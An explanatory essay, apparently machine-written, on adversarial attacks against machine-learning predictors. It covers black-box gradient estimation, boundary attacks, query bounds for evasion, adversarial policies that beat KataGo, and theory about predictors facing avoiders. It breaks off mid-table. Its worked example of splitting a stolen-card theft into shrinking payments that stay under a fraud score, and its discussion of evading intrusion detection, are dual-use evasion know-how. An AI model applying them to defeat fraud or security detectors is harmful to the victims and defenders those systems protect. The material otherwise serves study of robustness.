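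Transfer attacks without such corrections depend heavily on how similar the two models are. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) write in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* that these attacks often fail in network security because features and the links between them vary from one network to another.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

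If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can measure slopes directly. Suppose the probability of the wrong answer is 0.304 after a small step of 0.01 in some direction and 0.300 after the same step in the opposite direction. The slope in that direction is about (0.304 − 0.300) / 0.02 = 0.2. Measuring every pixel value of a 224 by 224 color image this way would take 301,056 queries for a single gradient.

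Attackers avoid most of that expense by changing all the pixels at once in a random direction *u* and averaging the results over a modest number of directions. An attack known as NES estimates the gradient as

*g* ≈ (1/*q*) Σ [*S*(*x* + *ηu<sub>k</sub>*) − *S*(*x* − *ηu<sub>k</sub>*)] / (2*η*) · *u<sub>k</sub>*,

where *S* is the logarithm of the probability of the wrong answer, *η* is the size of the test step, and *q* is the number of directions. The estimate is noisy, but it only has to point roughly the right way. The Bandits attack saves queries by carrying its estimate over from one step to the next. SignHunter looks only for the sign of each slope, flipping large blocks of signs first and then smaller ones. SimBA and Square Attack do without a gradient altogether. They propose a random change, such as a colored square, and keep it if the wrong answer becomes more likely.

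These methods can require thousands of queries per image when they work directly on pixels. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, needed fewer because they combined the methods with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. Their attack converts the original photograph to a noisier version, then rebuilds it with the diffusion model, using the target's scores to adjust each step toward a wrong prediction. With 720 queries per image, the attack reduced the average accuracy of eleven image classifiers to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the strongest transfer attack they tested. The score-based attack's images also looked more natural by a standard statistical measure.

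Their attack does not limit how far each pixel may move in the finished image, so the 720-query figure does not apply to attacks under the per-feature budget described above. Requiring the image to look like a natural photograph is reasonable if the attacker only has to avoid a human reviewer's suspicion. The attackers can strengthen the attack by querying the target for its second most likely class and steering the generator toward it. This lowered average accuracy by another 4.1 to 15.3 percentage points, depending on the attack, but too much steering can put recognizable features of the second class into the picture.

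### Following the boundary from labels alone

When a model returns only labels, a small change to the input usually doesn't change the label, so the attacker can't measure a slope. The attacker instead starts from an input that already gets the wrong answer, such as a photograph of something else, and moves it toward the input they want to use. A binary search along the line between the two finds a point almost exactly on the decision boundary.

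At that point even tiny changes affect the label. The attacker tries small random moves, reverses the direction of those that gave the right answer, and averages them all. The average points roughly straight across the boundary. The attacker takes a step in that direction, searches back toward the original input until the label is about to flip, and repeats. The changed input keeps its wrong label throughout as it looks more and more like the original.

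An attacker who sees only labels learns little from each answer and so needs many queries. Chen and colleagues found that on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, their score-based attack outperformed a label-only attack that had ten times as many queries. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer, who also saw only labels, needed thousands of queries.

### Evasion without learning the whole model

For some classifiers, theorists can state how many label queries an attacker needs in the worst case. In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues define the minimal adversarial cost as the lowest cost of any input that evades the classifier. An attacker succeeds by finding such an input at a cost of at most (1 + *ε*) times that minimum. Here *ε* is the permitted margin, not the perturbation budget.

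A classifier is convex-inducing if either the inputs it blocks or the inputs it allows form a convex region. Suppose the blocked region is convex, and the attacker wants to keep the total change to an ideal input small, adding up the sizes of the changes to all features. The inputs with a total change of at most *C* form a diamond around the ideal input. With *D* features, the diamond has 2*D* corners, each an input with one feature changed by *C*, up or down.

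The attacker queries the corners of the diamond. If one gets through, the attacker has an evasion at cost *C*. If the classifier blocks all of them, it must block everything inside the diamond, because the blocked region is convex and contains the corners. Either way, the attacker learns whether the minimum cost is above or below *C* and can find it by binary search.

With 1,000 features, ten rounds of this take at most 20,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues give a better bound, on the order of *L* + √*L* · *D*, where *D* is the number of features and *L* = log(1/*ε*). For *L* = 10, that is about 3,200 queries, ignoring constant factors.

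To learn the classifier, the attacker would have to map the whole boundary of the blocked region, including the parts far from the ideal input. Nelson and colleagues report that this is strictly harder than evasion for convex-inducing classifiers in general. For linear classifiers, whose boundary is flat, the two tasks take the same number of queries. A defender therefore can't assume that a model that is hard to copy is also hard to evade.

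If the allowed region is the convex one, finding that every corner is blocked doesn't rule out allowed inputs inside the diamond. The best method Nelson and colleagues know for this case needs about *D*<sup>5</sup> queries, or 10<sup>15</sup> for 1,000 features. That is polynomial, but no spammer could make that many queries. Many classifiers, including neural networks, need not have a convex region on either side. They may have small, separate pockets of allowed inputs arbitrarily close to the ideal one, and a search that relies only on labels can't be sure of finding them. The practical methods above may find an input that works, but they don't guarantee that it is nearly as close to the ideal as an allowed input can be.

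### When the altered input still has to work

Image attackers can change any pixel and still have an image, but most other attackers have to modify something that stops working if they change the wrong part. Vorobeychik points out that malware authors may be unable to alter features essential to what the program does. As in model extraction, an attacker may also calculate an ideal combination of features that no real email or program has.

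Network traffic is particularly hard to manipulate. Ennaji and colleagues consider attackers who want an intrusion detection system, which looks for malicious connections, to classify their traffic as harmless. Packet counts, byte counts and durations depend on one another, so changing one may change the others. Port numbers and protocol flags have fixed meanings, so changing them at random may break the connection or trigger another alarm. Added delays must be short enough to escape notice. The attacker often gets little feedback, perhaps just a yes or no, or an indirect signal such as response time, and frequent probing can itself raise an alert.

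The attacker still has an optimization problem, but with fewer inputs to choose from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief wants to take $900 from a stolen card, and a fraud model gives each payment the score

*s* = 0.005 × (amount in dollars) + 0.3 × (payments in the past hour, including this one).

The model blocks payments that score above 2. One payment of $900 scores 4.8. If the two features were independent, the thief could lower the amount to $100 and leave the count at 1, for a score of 0.8. But taking $900 in payments of $100 requires nine of them, and the ninth scores 3.2. The best equal split is four payments of $225, but the last scores 2.325, so the model blocks it. The thief can avoid this by making the payments smaller as the count rises. Payments of $340, $280, $220 and $60, in that order, total $900, and none scores above 2.

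So the link between the features makes the theft harder to plan but doesn't prevent it. The thief can take at most $1,140 within the hour, in six shrinking payments, and has to wait to take more. An attack that looks easy when features are treated as independent can be much harder in practice, and a test that ignores this will overstate the danger. A test can also understate the danger, because experienced attackers may find changes, such as waiting, that the model's designers never included in the budget.

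### KataGo

KataGo is a free program that plays Go far better than any human when it has enough computing time. In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid, surround territory, and capture groups by enclosing them. Its neural network predicts good moves and the probability of winning from a given position, and the program uses the network to search through possible continuations before it moves. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so one might expect it to have found and corrected its own weaknesses.

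In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position and see its output, but did not use its weights. The attacking program played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones when it won often enough. It learned only from its own side of the games, and when it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

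The first attack used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules in use. When the researchers then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the repaired program when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions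 per move, a setting at which it plays well above human strength. Against the original program, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it into positions that KataGo misjudges. A Go expert among the researchers studied the games and used the ring attack without a computer, winning more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot that other people ran on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other people used it against several other Go programs. The trained attacker was less successful against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

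In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to train it against the ring attack by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. After the attacker was trained further, it recovered much of its success with a slightly different ring.

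Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest and tried two repairs of their own. One alternated between attack and defense for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a design that builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's main developer had suggested that the convolutional design might be to blame for the misjudged rings. *Beyond the Board* (2024) adds a result at a higher search setting for the December 2023 network. Each row below is a new or retrained attack on a network that its makers had repaired or redesigned:

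| Network and repair | Attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, early passing forbidden | Ring | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| | | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023, more training of the same kind | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023, same network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
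| May 2024, positions from both recent attacks added | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

The repairs did make attacks harder. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games against the network that had gone through nine rounds when that network searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took relatively little computation. But KataGo learned to handle only the particular rings it had seen, while a person who understands one ring can handle the others. Having ruled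 out the convolutional design as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, in which the program rarely meets an opponent that plays differently from itself.

The top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favor, after months of studying the program, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). The newspaper describes the deciding game as calm, territorial play, so that game is not evidence that the ring attack still works. KataGo now also has a transformer-based network. AI Sensei, which sells game analysis that uses the network, reports in *Transformers are here* that it misreads complicated fights less often. Fewer mistakes in normal games would not show that the new network resists an opponent trained to cause them, and the vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues built is a reason to doubt that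 it does. The May 2024 result remains the last in this series of attacks on KataGo's official networks.

### The Norwegian day traders

Two Norwegian day traders exploited a pricing algorithm in 2007 and 2008 without using machine learning themselves. The algorithm belonged to Timber Hill, a unit of the American broker Interactive Brokers. It continually offered to buy and sell thinly traded shares on the Oslo stock exchange and adjusted its prices after each trade. The traders noticed that a very small trade moved the prices as much as a large one.

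An invented example shows how a trader could profit from this. Suppose the program sells at 10.00 kroner and buys at 9.90, and raises both prices by 0.05 after every purchase, whatever its size. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 10.00, then makes ten purchases of one share each, at prices rising from 10.05 to 10.50. The program will now buy at 10.45. The trader sells all 1,010 shares at that price and makes about 450 kroner before fees. The trader loses nothing by moving the price, because the ten single shares cost 102.75 kroner and sell for 104.50.

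The traders had only black-box access, and every query was a trade that put real money at risk. But the program published its new price after each trade, so they could see the effect at once. They did not need to know its code or reconstruct the rest of its behavior. A rule that gave more weight to larger trades would have made this trading pattern far less profitable.

The authorities prosecuted both men for market manipulation. The case was legally difficult because the trades were genuine and the program had accepted every price. In 2010 the Oslo District Court found that the men had sent false or misleading signals about supply, demand and price, and gave them suspended prison sentences and fines. The Supreme Court of Norway cleared them in 2012.

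## Why can no predictor be always right about someone who can see its prediction?

A better pricing rule would have protected Timber Hill from the two Norwegian traders, and KataGo's developers trained it to resist the first version of the ring attack. But no improvement can make a predictor always right about an opponent who knows its prediction before deciding the outcome.

The simplest case is the children's game of matching pennies. Two players each put down a coin, heads or tails up. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If both reveal their coins at the same time, neither has an advantage. But if the player who wants a match has to show their coin first, the other player can win every round by putting down the opposite side. Anyone who publishes a prediction of somebody's choice is in the same position as the player who shows their coin first. An agent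 that exploits this by trying to do the opposite of whatever others predict about it is called an avoider.

### The proof and its premises

Let *P* be the prediction, 1 for "yes, the avoider will do it" and 0 for "no". Let *A* be what happens, 1 if the avoider does it and 0 otherwise.

1. The predictor commits to a value of *P*, either 0 or 1.
2. The avoider learns *P* before acting.
3. The avoider does the opposite, so *A* = 1 − *P*.
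4. The prediction is true only if *P* = *A*. With step 3, this means *P* = 1 − *P*, so *P* would have to be ½.
5. *P* is either 0 or 1, so every prediction open to the predictor is false.

The proof doesn't depend on how the predictor arrived at *P*, so better data or a larger model makes no difference. It also works with more than two options, because the avoider can pick any option other than the predicted one. The avoider can even be a simple program that reads a binary digit and prints the other one.

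The proof needs four premises, and a prediction can come true if any of them fails:

| Premise | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The predictor announces its prediction, or reaches it by a procedure that others can repeat | If the prediction depends on a fresh coin toss or on secret data, the avoider can only guess it |
| The avoider has access to the announcement, or to the data and the procedure | A prediction in a sealed envelope can be right |
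| The avoider has time to react | A prediction that reaches the avoider after the choice can be right |
| The avoider can act otherwise and wants to | "You will fall if you step off the roof" stays true after you hear it |

Attackers of deployed models often satisfy only some of these conditions. Spammers can't change the fact that their message is spam, so the argument doesn't apply to them. A burglar who gets hold of a police forecast of tonight's break-ins is in a much stronger position, because the burglar decides where one of them will happen.

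A predictor can get around the third premise by issuing its prediction too late for the avoider to react, but a forecast that arrives a millisecond before the event is rarely useful.

### An avoider who works out the prediction alone

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven thought that someone could avoid a predicted outcome without being told the prediction. He started from forecasts that can fail because people hear them, such as the pollster George Gallup's "Dewey will win". But people can also infer a prediction from how others act. If an insurance agent refuses to cover a bad driver, the driver can infer that the agent expects another crash, and may drive more carefully as a result.

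The driver could do without even this hint if he knew everything the agent knew and could reason equally well. Scriven sets three conditions:

1. The avoider chooses rationally between two or more actions, all of them physically possible.
2. The avoider values surprising the predictor more than any difference between the actions themselves.
3. The avoider knows the predictor's information and can calculate what follows from it before having to choose.

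The second condition holds when *u*, the extra value of an action the predictor did not expect, is larger than the gap in value between the best and worst actions. Suppose a commuter values the coast road at 10 and the highway at 7. If surprising the predictor is worth more than 3, the commuter will contradict any prediction. If it is worth only 1, the prediction "coast road" comes true even when the commuter hears it. For many people, surprising the predictor is presumably worth less than the gap most of the time.

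If the predictor's information correctly implied that the avoider would choose some action, the avoider would calculate the same thing and choose another, making the implication false. Scriven concludes that the information either contains an error or implies no prediction. He considers this much more serious than the familiar problem of forecasts that fail once people hear them, because a forecaster can solve that problem by keeping the prediction secret, whereas here no prediction can be made at all.

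An avoider who can't work out the prediction can still choose at random among *n* actions, and will then match the prediction one time in *n*. Knowing the prediction removes that risk, so by Scriven's calculation this knowledge is worth *u*/*n*, where *u* is the value of a surprise. That is half of *u* with two actions but a tenth with ten, so access to the prediction matters most to an avoider with few alternatives.

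One objection is that the argument assumes what it should prove, because a person about whom we knew everything might be unable to do anything but what we predicted. Scriven answers with an experiment. Someone guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. Each guess has a one-in-two chance of matching the prediction an omniscient observer would have made. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so he has almost certainly contradicted at least one prediction based on complete knowledge. He admits that the point is obvious without the experiment, since anyone can learn to look right on hearing "left".

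Scriven also admits that an avoider can't defeat every predictor at once, but at most one fewer than the number of available actions. If two people make opposite predictions about a yes-or-no choice, one of them will be right. A predictor can also succeed by using information the avoider doesn't suspect it has. Scriven advises saving such information until the stakes are high, because acting on it is likely to alert the avoider to the leak.

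### Who finishes calculating first

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, accept part of this argument. Many people respond to it by proposing that the predictor work out a prediction and then reverse it. Lewis and Richardson reply that however many times the predictor reverses it, the avoider will still contradict the final prediction. Their own objection concerns how much calculation each side needs.

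The predictor's failure is only interesting if the predictor was as good as a predictor can be, which includes having enough computing capacity to finish its calculations. The avoider must be able to finish its own too, or it will have no prediction to contradict. But each has to work out what the other will do, including the other's calculations about it, so the more one calculates, the more the other has to. Scriven assumed that both could have enough capacity to finish. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to believe it.

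Suppose each side has to retrace all of the other's steps and then take 10 more of its own (an invented number). If the predictor has *p* steps available and the avoider has *a*, the predictor finishes only if *p* ≥ *a* + 10, and the avoider finishes only if *a* ≥ *p* + 10. They can't both finish, because *p* would have to be at least *p* + 20.

| Steps for the predictor | Steps for the avoider | Who finishes | Result |
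|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 100 | The predictor | The prediction comes true |
| 110 | 120 | The avoider | The predictor can only guess, and the avoider may be able to work out even the guess |
| 110 | 110 | Neither | Both guess |

For any avoider, there could be a predictor with enough capacity, and for any predictor, there could be an avoider with enough capacity. It doesn't follow that a predictor and an avoider could both have enough capacity against each other, just as every number has a larger one but no two numbers are each larger than the other. Lewis and Richardson think this difference is easy to miss in ordinary language, because "both can in principle do enough" could mean either thing.

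They also consider an avoider who can calculate for as long as it takes before choosing. They grant that nobody could predict such an avoider. But if avoiders can calculate without limit, so can predictors, and then each would wait for the other and neither would ever finish. They deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

This reply works against an avoider who has to reconstruct the prediction, but not against one who can read it. If the predictor must commit to a yes-or-no prediction at a set time before the action, and the avoider can see it, the avoider only has to do the opposite. A one-line program can do this, however much computing power the predictor has. People dealing with deployed models are often in this easier position, because the model returns its answer to anyone who sends a query.

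### Predicting from outside

An avoider's behavior may be completely determined. Suppose a closed, deterministic world contains two machines. The first prints 0 or 1 as its prediction, and prints 0 if its calculation doesn't settle on an answer. The second reads the printout and displays the other digit. An observer outside this world, whose predictions don't affect it, can work out that the first machine will print 0 and the second will display 1, and can be right every time. The first machine's memory might even contain the same correct prediction, but if the machine printed 1 to report it, the second machine would display 0.

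The equations show why the observer's position matters. In a deterministic world, the starting state *U*<sub>0</sub> fixes both the printout *P* and the display *A*:

*P* = *g*(*U*<sub>0</sub>) and *A* = *h*(*U*<sub>0</sub>).

The outside observer makes a separate prediction *P*\*, which is right if *P*\* = *A*. This is always possible because *P*\* doesn't appear in the other equations. The first machine is right only if *P* = *A*, which is a third equation for two quantities that the first two equations have already settled. This equation can still hold. For example, any prediction would be true if the second machine copied the printout. But it never holds if the second machine is an avoider.

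Philosophers call these external and embedded predictability. Every real observer is inside the universe, but a psychologist who locks a written prediction in a drawer is close enough to an external one for most purposes. The person it concerns can't see the prediction, so the argument doesn't rule out its being right.

So Scriven went too far when he concluded that the predictor's information implies no prediction. That information may well imply what the avoider will do, but the predictor makes the conclusion false by stating it where the avoider will find it. Scriven was more careful about determinism. He thought that what people and computers do can in principle be explained exactly, apart from quantum effects, and that it is a mistake to equate determinism with predictability.

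### Sequences that defeat a given predictor

With a copy of a predictor's code, an avoider doesn't have to wait for its predictions. The avoider can write down in advance a sequence of events that the predictor will get wrong from beginning to end. Take a rule that predicts whichever of the digits 0 and 1 has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. At each step, the avoider works out the prediction and writes the other digit:

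| Digits so far | Prediction | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result is a simple alternating sequence, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the rule is wrong about every digit. An engineer could improve the rule by adding a test for alternating digits, but the same procedure would then produce another sequence that the improved rule always gets wrong.

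Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam used one in 1963 to argue that no computable rule of induction can learn every computable pattern. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves a version that also accounts for program length. He counts a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. For every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it always gets wrong and so never learns. The program that generates this sequence is hardly longer than the predictor, since it consists of the predictor and a few instructions that reverse each prediction.

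A predictor that learns every sequence that a program of up to *n* bits can generate must therefore be roughly *n* bits long or more. If it were much shorter, a program of at most *n* bits could generate the sequence built against it, which it fails to learn. Predictors of about that length exist, but Legg proves that beyond some value of *n*, which he expects to be around 1,000, no proof from a given set of axioms can identify one. A simple predictor can still learn some very complicated sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that ends in an unbroken run of zeros, however irregular its beginning.

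A predictor that chooses its answers partly at random won't be wrong every time, but it hardly does better than tossing a coin. An avoider with the predictor's code can estimate how likely the predictor is to choose each digit, then continue the sequence with the less likely one.

A predictor can escape the diagonal argument if the avoider can't compute the predictor's answers. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method that uses a weighted combination of all computable hypotheses about a sequence. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains that the method is reliable for every process a computer could carry out. No computer can run the method, so an avoider can't use a program to construct a sequence against it. A sequence that no program could generate might still defeat it.

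Legg describes a computable predictor that avoids this problem in a similar way. Before predicting the digit after the *n*th, it runs every program of length *n* or less for 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> steps and keeps those whose output matches the digits so far. After a limited number of early digits, it correctly predicts the rest of any sequence that some program can generate in fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps for the *n*th digit. A program can be written to output the opposite of each prediction, but it would first have to repeat the predictor's calculation, which takes more steps than that limit allows.

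### A race between programs

*Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (Hibbard, 2008) describes a game in which both sides react to each other's past choices. In each round, a program called the evader outputs 0 or 1 after reading all past predictions, and the predictor outputs 0 or 1 after reading all the evader's past digits. The predictor wins the round if the two digits match. The game is repeated matching pennies, and neither side sees the other's current choice.

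Hibbard proves that for any computable limit on running time, there is a predictor that eventually wins every round against every evader that runs within the limit, and an evader that does the same against every predictor that runs within it. In each round, the winning predictor runs every program up to a certain length on its own past predictions, discards those whose output doesn't match what the evader has done, and predicts what the first remaining program would do next. The length increases with each round, so the programs eventually include the real evader.

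A list of three candidates is enough to show the procedure. Candidate A always outputs 1. Candidate B starts with 0 and then copies the predictor's previous prediction. Candidate C starts with 1 and then outputs the opposite of the previous prediction. C is the real evader, and the predictor tries the candidates in alphabetical order:

| Round | Candidate in use | Prediction | Evader's digit | Candidate discarded |
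|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | B |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0 | A |
| 3 | C | 0 | 0 | None |
| 4 | C | 1 | 1 | None |

From round 3 on, the predictor is always right about an opponent that does the opposite of the predictor's previous prediction. In the full version, only finitely many wrong candidates come before the real evader. Past a certain round, each of these can cause at most one more error, because the predictor discards it as soon as it disagrees with the evader's digits. The winning evader is the predictor's program with its output reversed. The two results don't contradict each other, because simulating every opponent within a time limit takes far longer than the limit, so neither winner is among the opponents that the other is certain to beat.

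The simulation quickly becomes impractical. With a limit of 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, round 30 requires running about 2 billion programs for up to 2 billion steps each, which could take about 150 years at a billion steps per second. Thirty bits is less than a four-letter word takes up in an ordinary text file. Hibbard took the design from Legg's predictor, which he concedes would need more computing time than our universe could provide.

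Hibbard therefore also tested small programs that used lookup tables to learn an opponent's habits. A program's table, whose size represented its computing resources, grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one side eventually took all the resources and kept them. When Hibbard made both sides choose at random more often, neither could keep all the resources. These experiments are only weak evidence that the side with more computing power usually wins, because Hibbard gives no figures and the rule that gave winners larger tables made it more likely from the start that one side would take everything.

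The attacks on KataGo are a reason to doubt this as a general rule, since they succeeded with far less computation than it took to train KataGo. But the attackers had access to KataGo's predictions, which probably made up for much of the difference, because an opponent who can look up a prediction doesn't need to simulate the process that produced it.

### Forecasts that stay true after people hear them

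An avoider can contradict every yes-or-no prediction because there is nothing between yes and no. Forecasts of a quantity leave more room. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative forecast changes what people do and so invalidates itself. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied with a theory of price forecasts, and Herbert Simon published a similar answer about elections in the same year. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, present the common core of the two. If *R*(*p*) is the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes *p*, the forecaster needs a fixed point, a forecast that remains true after people have reacted to it:

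*R*(*p*) = *p*.

Suppose a radio station forecasts the share of commuters who will drive over a bridge, and some of them stay away if they expect it to be full. If the station announces *p*, the actual share is 0.7 − 0.4*p*. Announcing 0.7 leads to a share of 0.42, so that forecast is badly wrong. The forecast is correct if *p* = 0.7 − 0.4*p*, which gives 1.4*p* = 0.7 and *p* = 0.5. If the station announces that half the commuters will use the bridge, half of them do, even though the announcement changes some of their plans.

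Such a forecast exists whenever *R* is continuous (has no jumps) and both the forecast and the outcome lie between 0 and 1. The gap *R*(*p*) − *p* can't be negative at *p* = 0, because the outcome is at least 0, and it can't be positive at *p* = 1, because the outcome is at most 1. Since the gap is also continuous, it must be zero for some *p* from 0 to 1, and that forecast is true. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon could rely on a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

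A crowd can have a fixed point even if every person reacts abruptly. Each commuter either takes the bridge or doesn't, but one may stay away once the forecast exceeds 30% and another only when it exceeds 80%. As the forecast rises, commuters drop out a few at a time, so the total number taking the bridge changes almost smoothly. A single avoider has one threshold, where the outcome jumps from one extreme to the other.

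Scriven claimed that an avoider can falsify statistical forecasts just as easily. If someone predicts that he will choose from the first half of his options *r*% of the time, he can do so (100 − *r*)% of the time instead. This rule fails when *r* is 50, because the forecast then comes true. To defeat every forecast, an avoider needs a rule with a jump, such as always choosing from the first half if the forecast is below 50% and never doing so if it is 50% or more. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

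A jump doesn't always force such a large error. The forum post *The Unexpected Clanging* describes a monkey in one of two boxes and a player who has to estimate the probability *p* that it is in the first. A computer that can foresee the estimate sets the true probability to *p*/2, or to 1 if the estimate is 0. No estimate is correct, because only 0 equals half of itself, and an estimate of 0 makes the true probability 1. But an estimate of 0.01 is off by only 0.005, and the player can make the error as small as they like by choosing a smaller positive estimate.

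Scriven pointed out in reply to Simon that election results may jump in a more harmful way when the forecast crosses 50%. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote without a published forecast, but voters who make up 5% of the total desert her if a forecast shows her winning. She gets 47% if the forecast is above 50% and 52% if it is 50% or lower, so no forecast of her vote can be right. If she started with 56%, she would still get 51% after the desertions, and a forecast of 51% would be correct.

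Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasters who choose at random between several forecasts can always find ones that agree with the outcomes on average, however abruptly people react. These forecasts may still explain none of the variation in the outcomes.

### Finding such a forecast, and whether it helps

Even when a fixed point exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. According to Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know every equation that governs the market, including how far people will believe the forecast. If only half the commuters believed the radio station, their reaction would be half as strong, and the share on the bridge would be 0.7 − 0.2*p*. An announcement of 0.5 would then lead to a share of 0.6, and the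 correct forecast would be about 0.58. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

A forecaster may still find a fixed point by trial and error. The radio station could start with a forecast of 0.7 and then announce each day the share it observed the day before. Its forecasts would be 0.7, 0.42, 0.532, 0.487 and 0.505, and each error would be 0.4 times the size of the last. (Companies that retrain a model on people's reactions to the previous version do much the same.) But if the share were 1 − *p*, the station would alternate between 0.7 and 0.3 forever, even though a forecast of 0.5 would have been right on the first day.

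Simon's forecaster also depends on secrecy. Scriven observed that the forecaster succeeds by knowing how people would vote without a forecast and how they will respond to one, neither of which the voters know. An avoider with enough money could repeat the poll, estimate the response, and change enough votes to make the forecast wrong. Even a forecast at a fixed point of the public's ordinary reactions can therefore fail if someone sets out to defeat it.

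Some situations have more than one fixed point. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same as others. Commuters who avoid a crowded bridge are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If all the depositors trust a forecaster, they will all withdraw their money if the forecaster announces that everyone will, and none of them will if the forecaster announces that nobody will. Either forecast comes true, so a perfect record would be little evidence that the forecaster understands banks.

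A forecast can also be useful because people respond to it in a way that makes it false. The driver who takes more care after the insurance agent's refusal proves the agent wrong and may avoid a crash. If a radio forecast of a traffic jam keeps enough commuters off a bridge, the jam doesn't happen, and those who do cross get to work on time.

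## How well can a predictor do when its next prediction is hidden?

Even when both players in matching pennies reveal their coins at the same time, the player who wants a match can come out ahead if the other player's choices follow a pattern. Most people's choices do, even when they try to be unpredictable.

One reason is that people misjudge what randomness looks like. *Electronic mind reader* (2009), a blog post about a machine that plays this game, says that people avoid long runs because they wrongly think 1010110 is more random than 1111000. A fair coin is equally likely to produce either sequence. In 100 tosses, the chance of a run of five or more identical results is about 97%. Someone who never allows such a run is easier to predict, because after four heads in a row they are certain to choose tails.

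### Two machines at Bell Laboratories

In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories each built a machine to play matching pennies against their colleagues. In his abstract for *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956), Hagelbarger justified the work by saying that a computer that could adjust to a changing environment might be valuable to the telephone industry, which served large numbers of people with changing needs. Shannon's machine was simpler, with about half as many relays, the electrical switches that served as memory. Each machine won a round by matching the human's choice, and it made its own choice before receiving the human's.

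SEER sorted every moment of the game into one of eight situations, according to three facts: whether the machine had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it had won the last play. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, describe what it stored for each situation:

- A counter went up by 1 whenever repeating the previous choice would have won and down by 1 whenever changing would have won. It stopped at +3 and −3, so that old habits of the opponent's could not outweigh recent ones for long.
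- A second record held the results of the last two plays in that situation. If the machine had won both, it followed the counter. If it had won one, it followed the counter with odds of three to one. If it had lost both, it chose at random.

Shannon's machine also used eight situations, but he defined them from the human player's point of view. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes the list from his memo. In one situation, for example, the player loses, plays the same side again, and wins. The player may then stay with that side or change. If the player did the same thing the last two times this situation came up, the machine predicted the same choice again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

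Breazu and colleagues programmed both machines and printed a 27-round game in which one copy of Shannon's machine plays against another. The opponent chooses heads in the first four rounds and wins them all. Before rounds 3 and 4, it has won, repeated its choice and won again, and both times it then stays with heads. The same situation comes up in round 5, so the machine predicts heads and gets its first point.

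The situation "lost, stayed, won" comes up five times in the same game:

| Round | What the opponent did the last two times | Machine's choice | Opponent's choice | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
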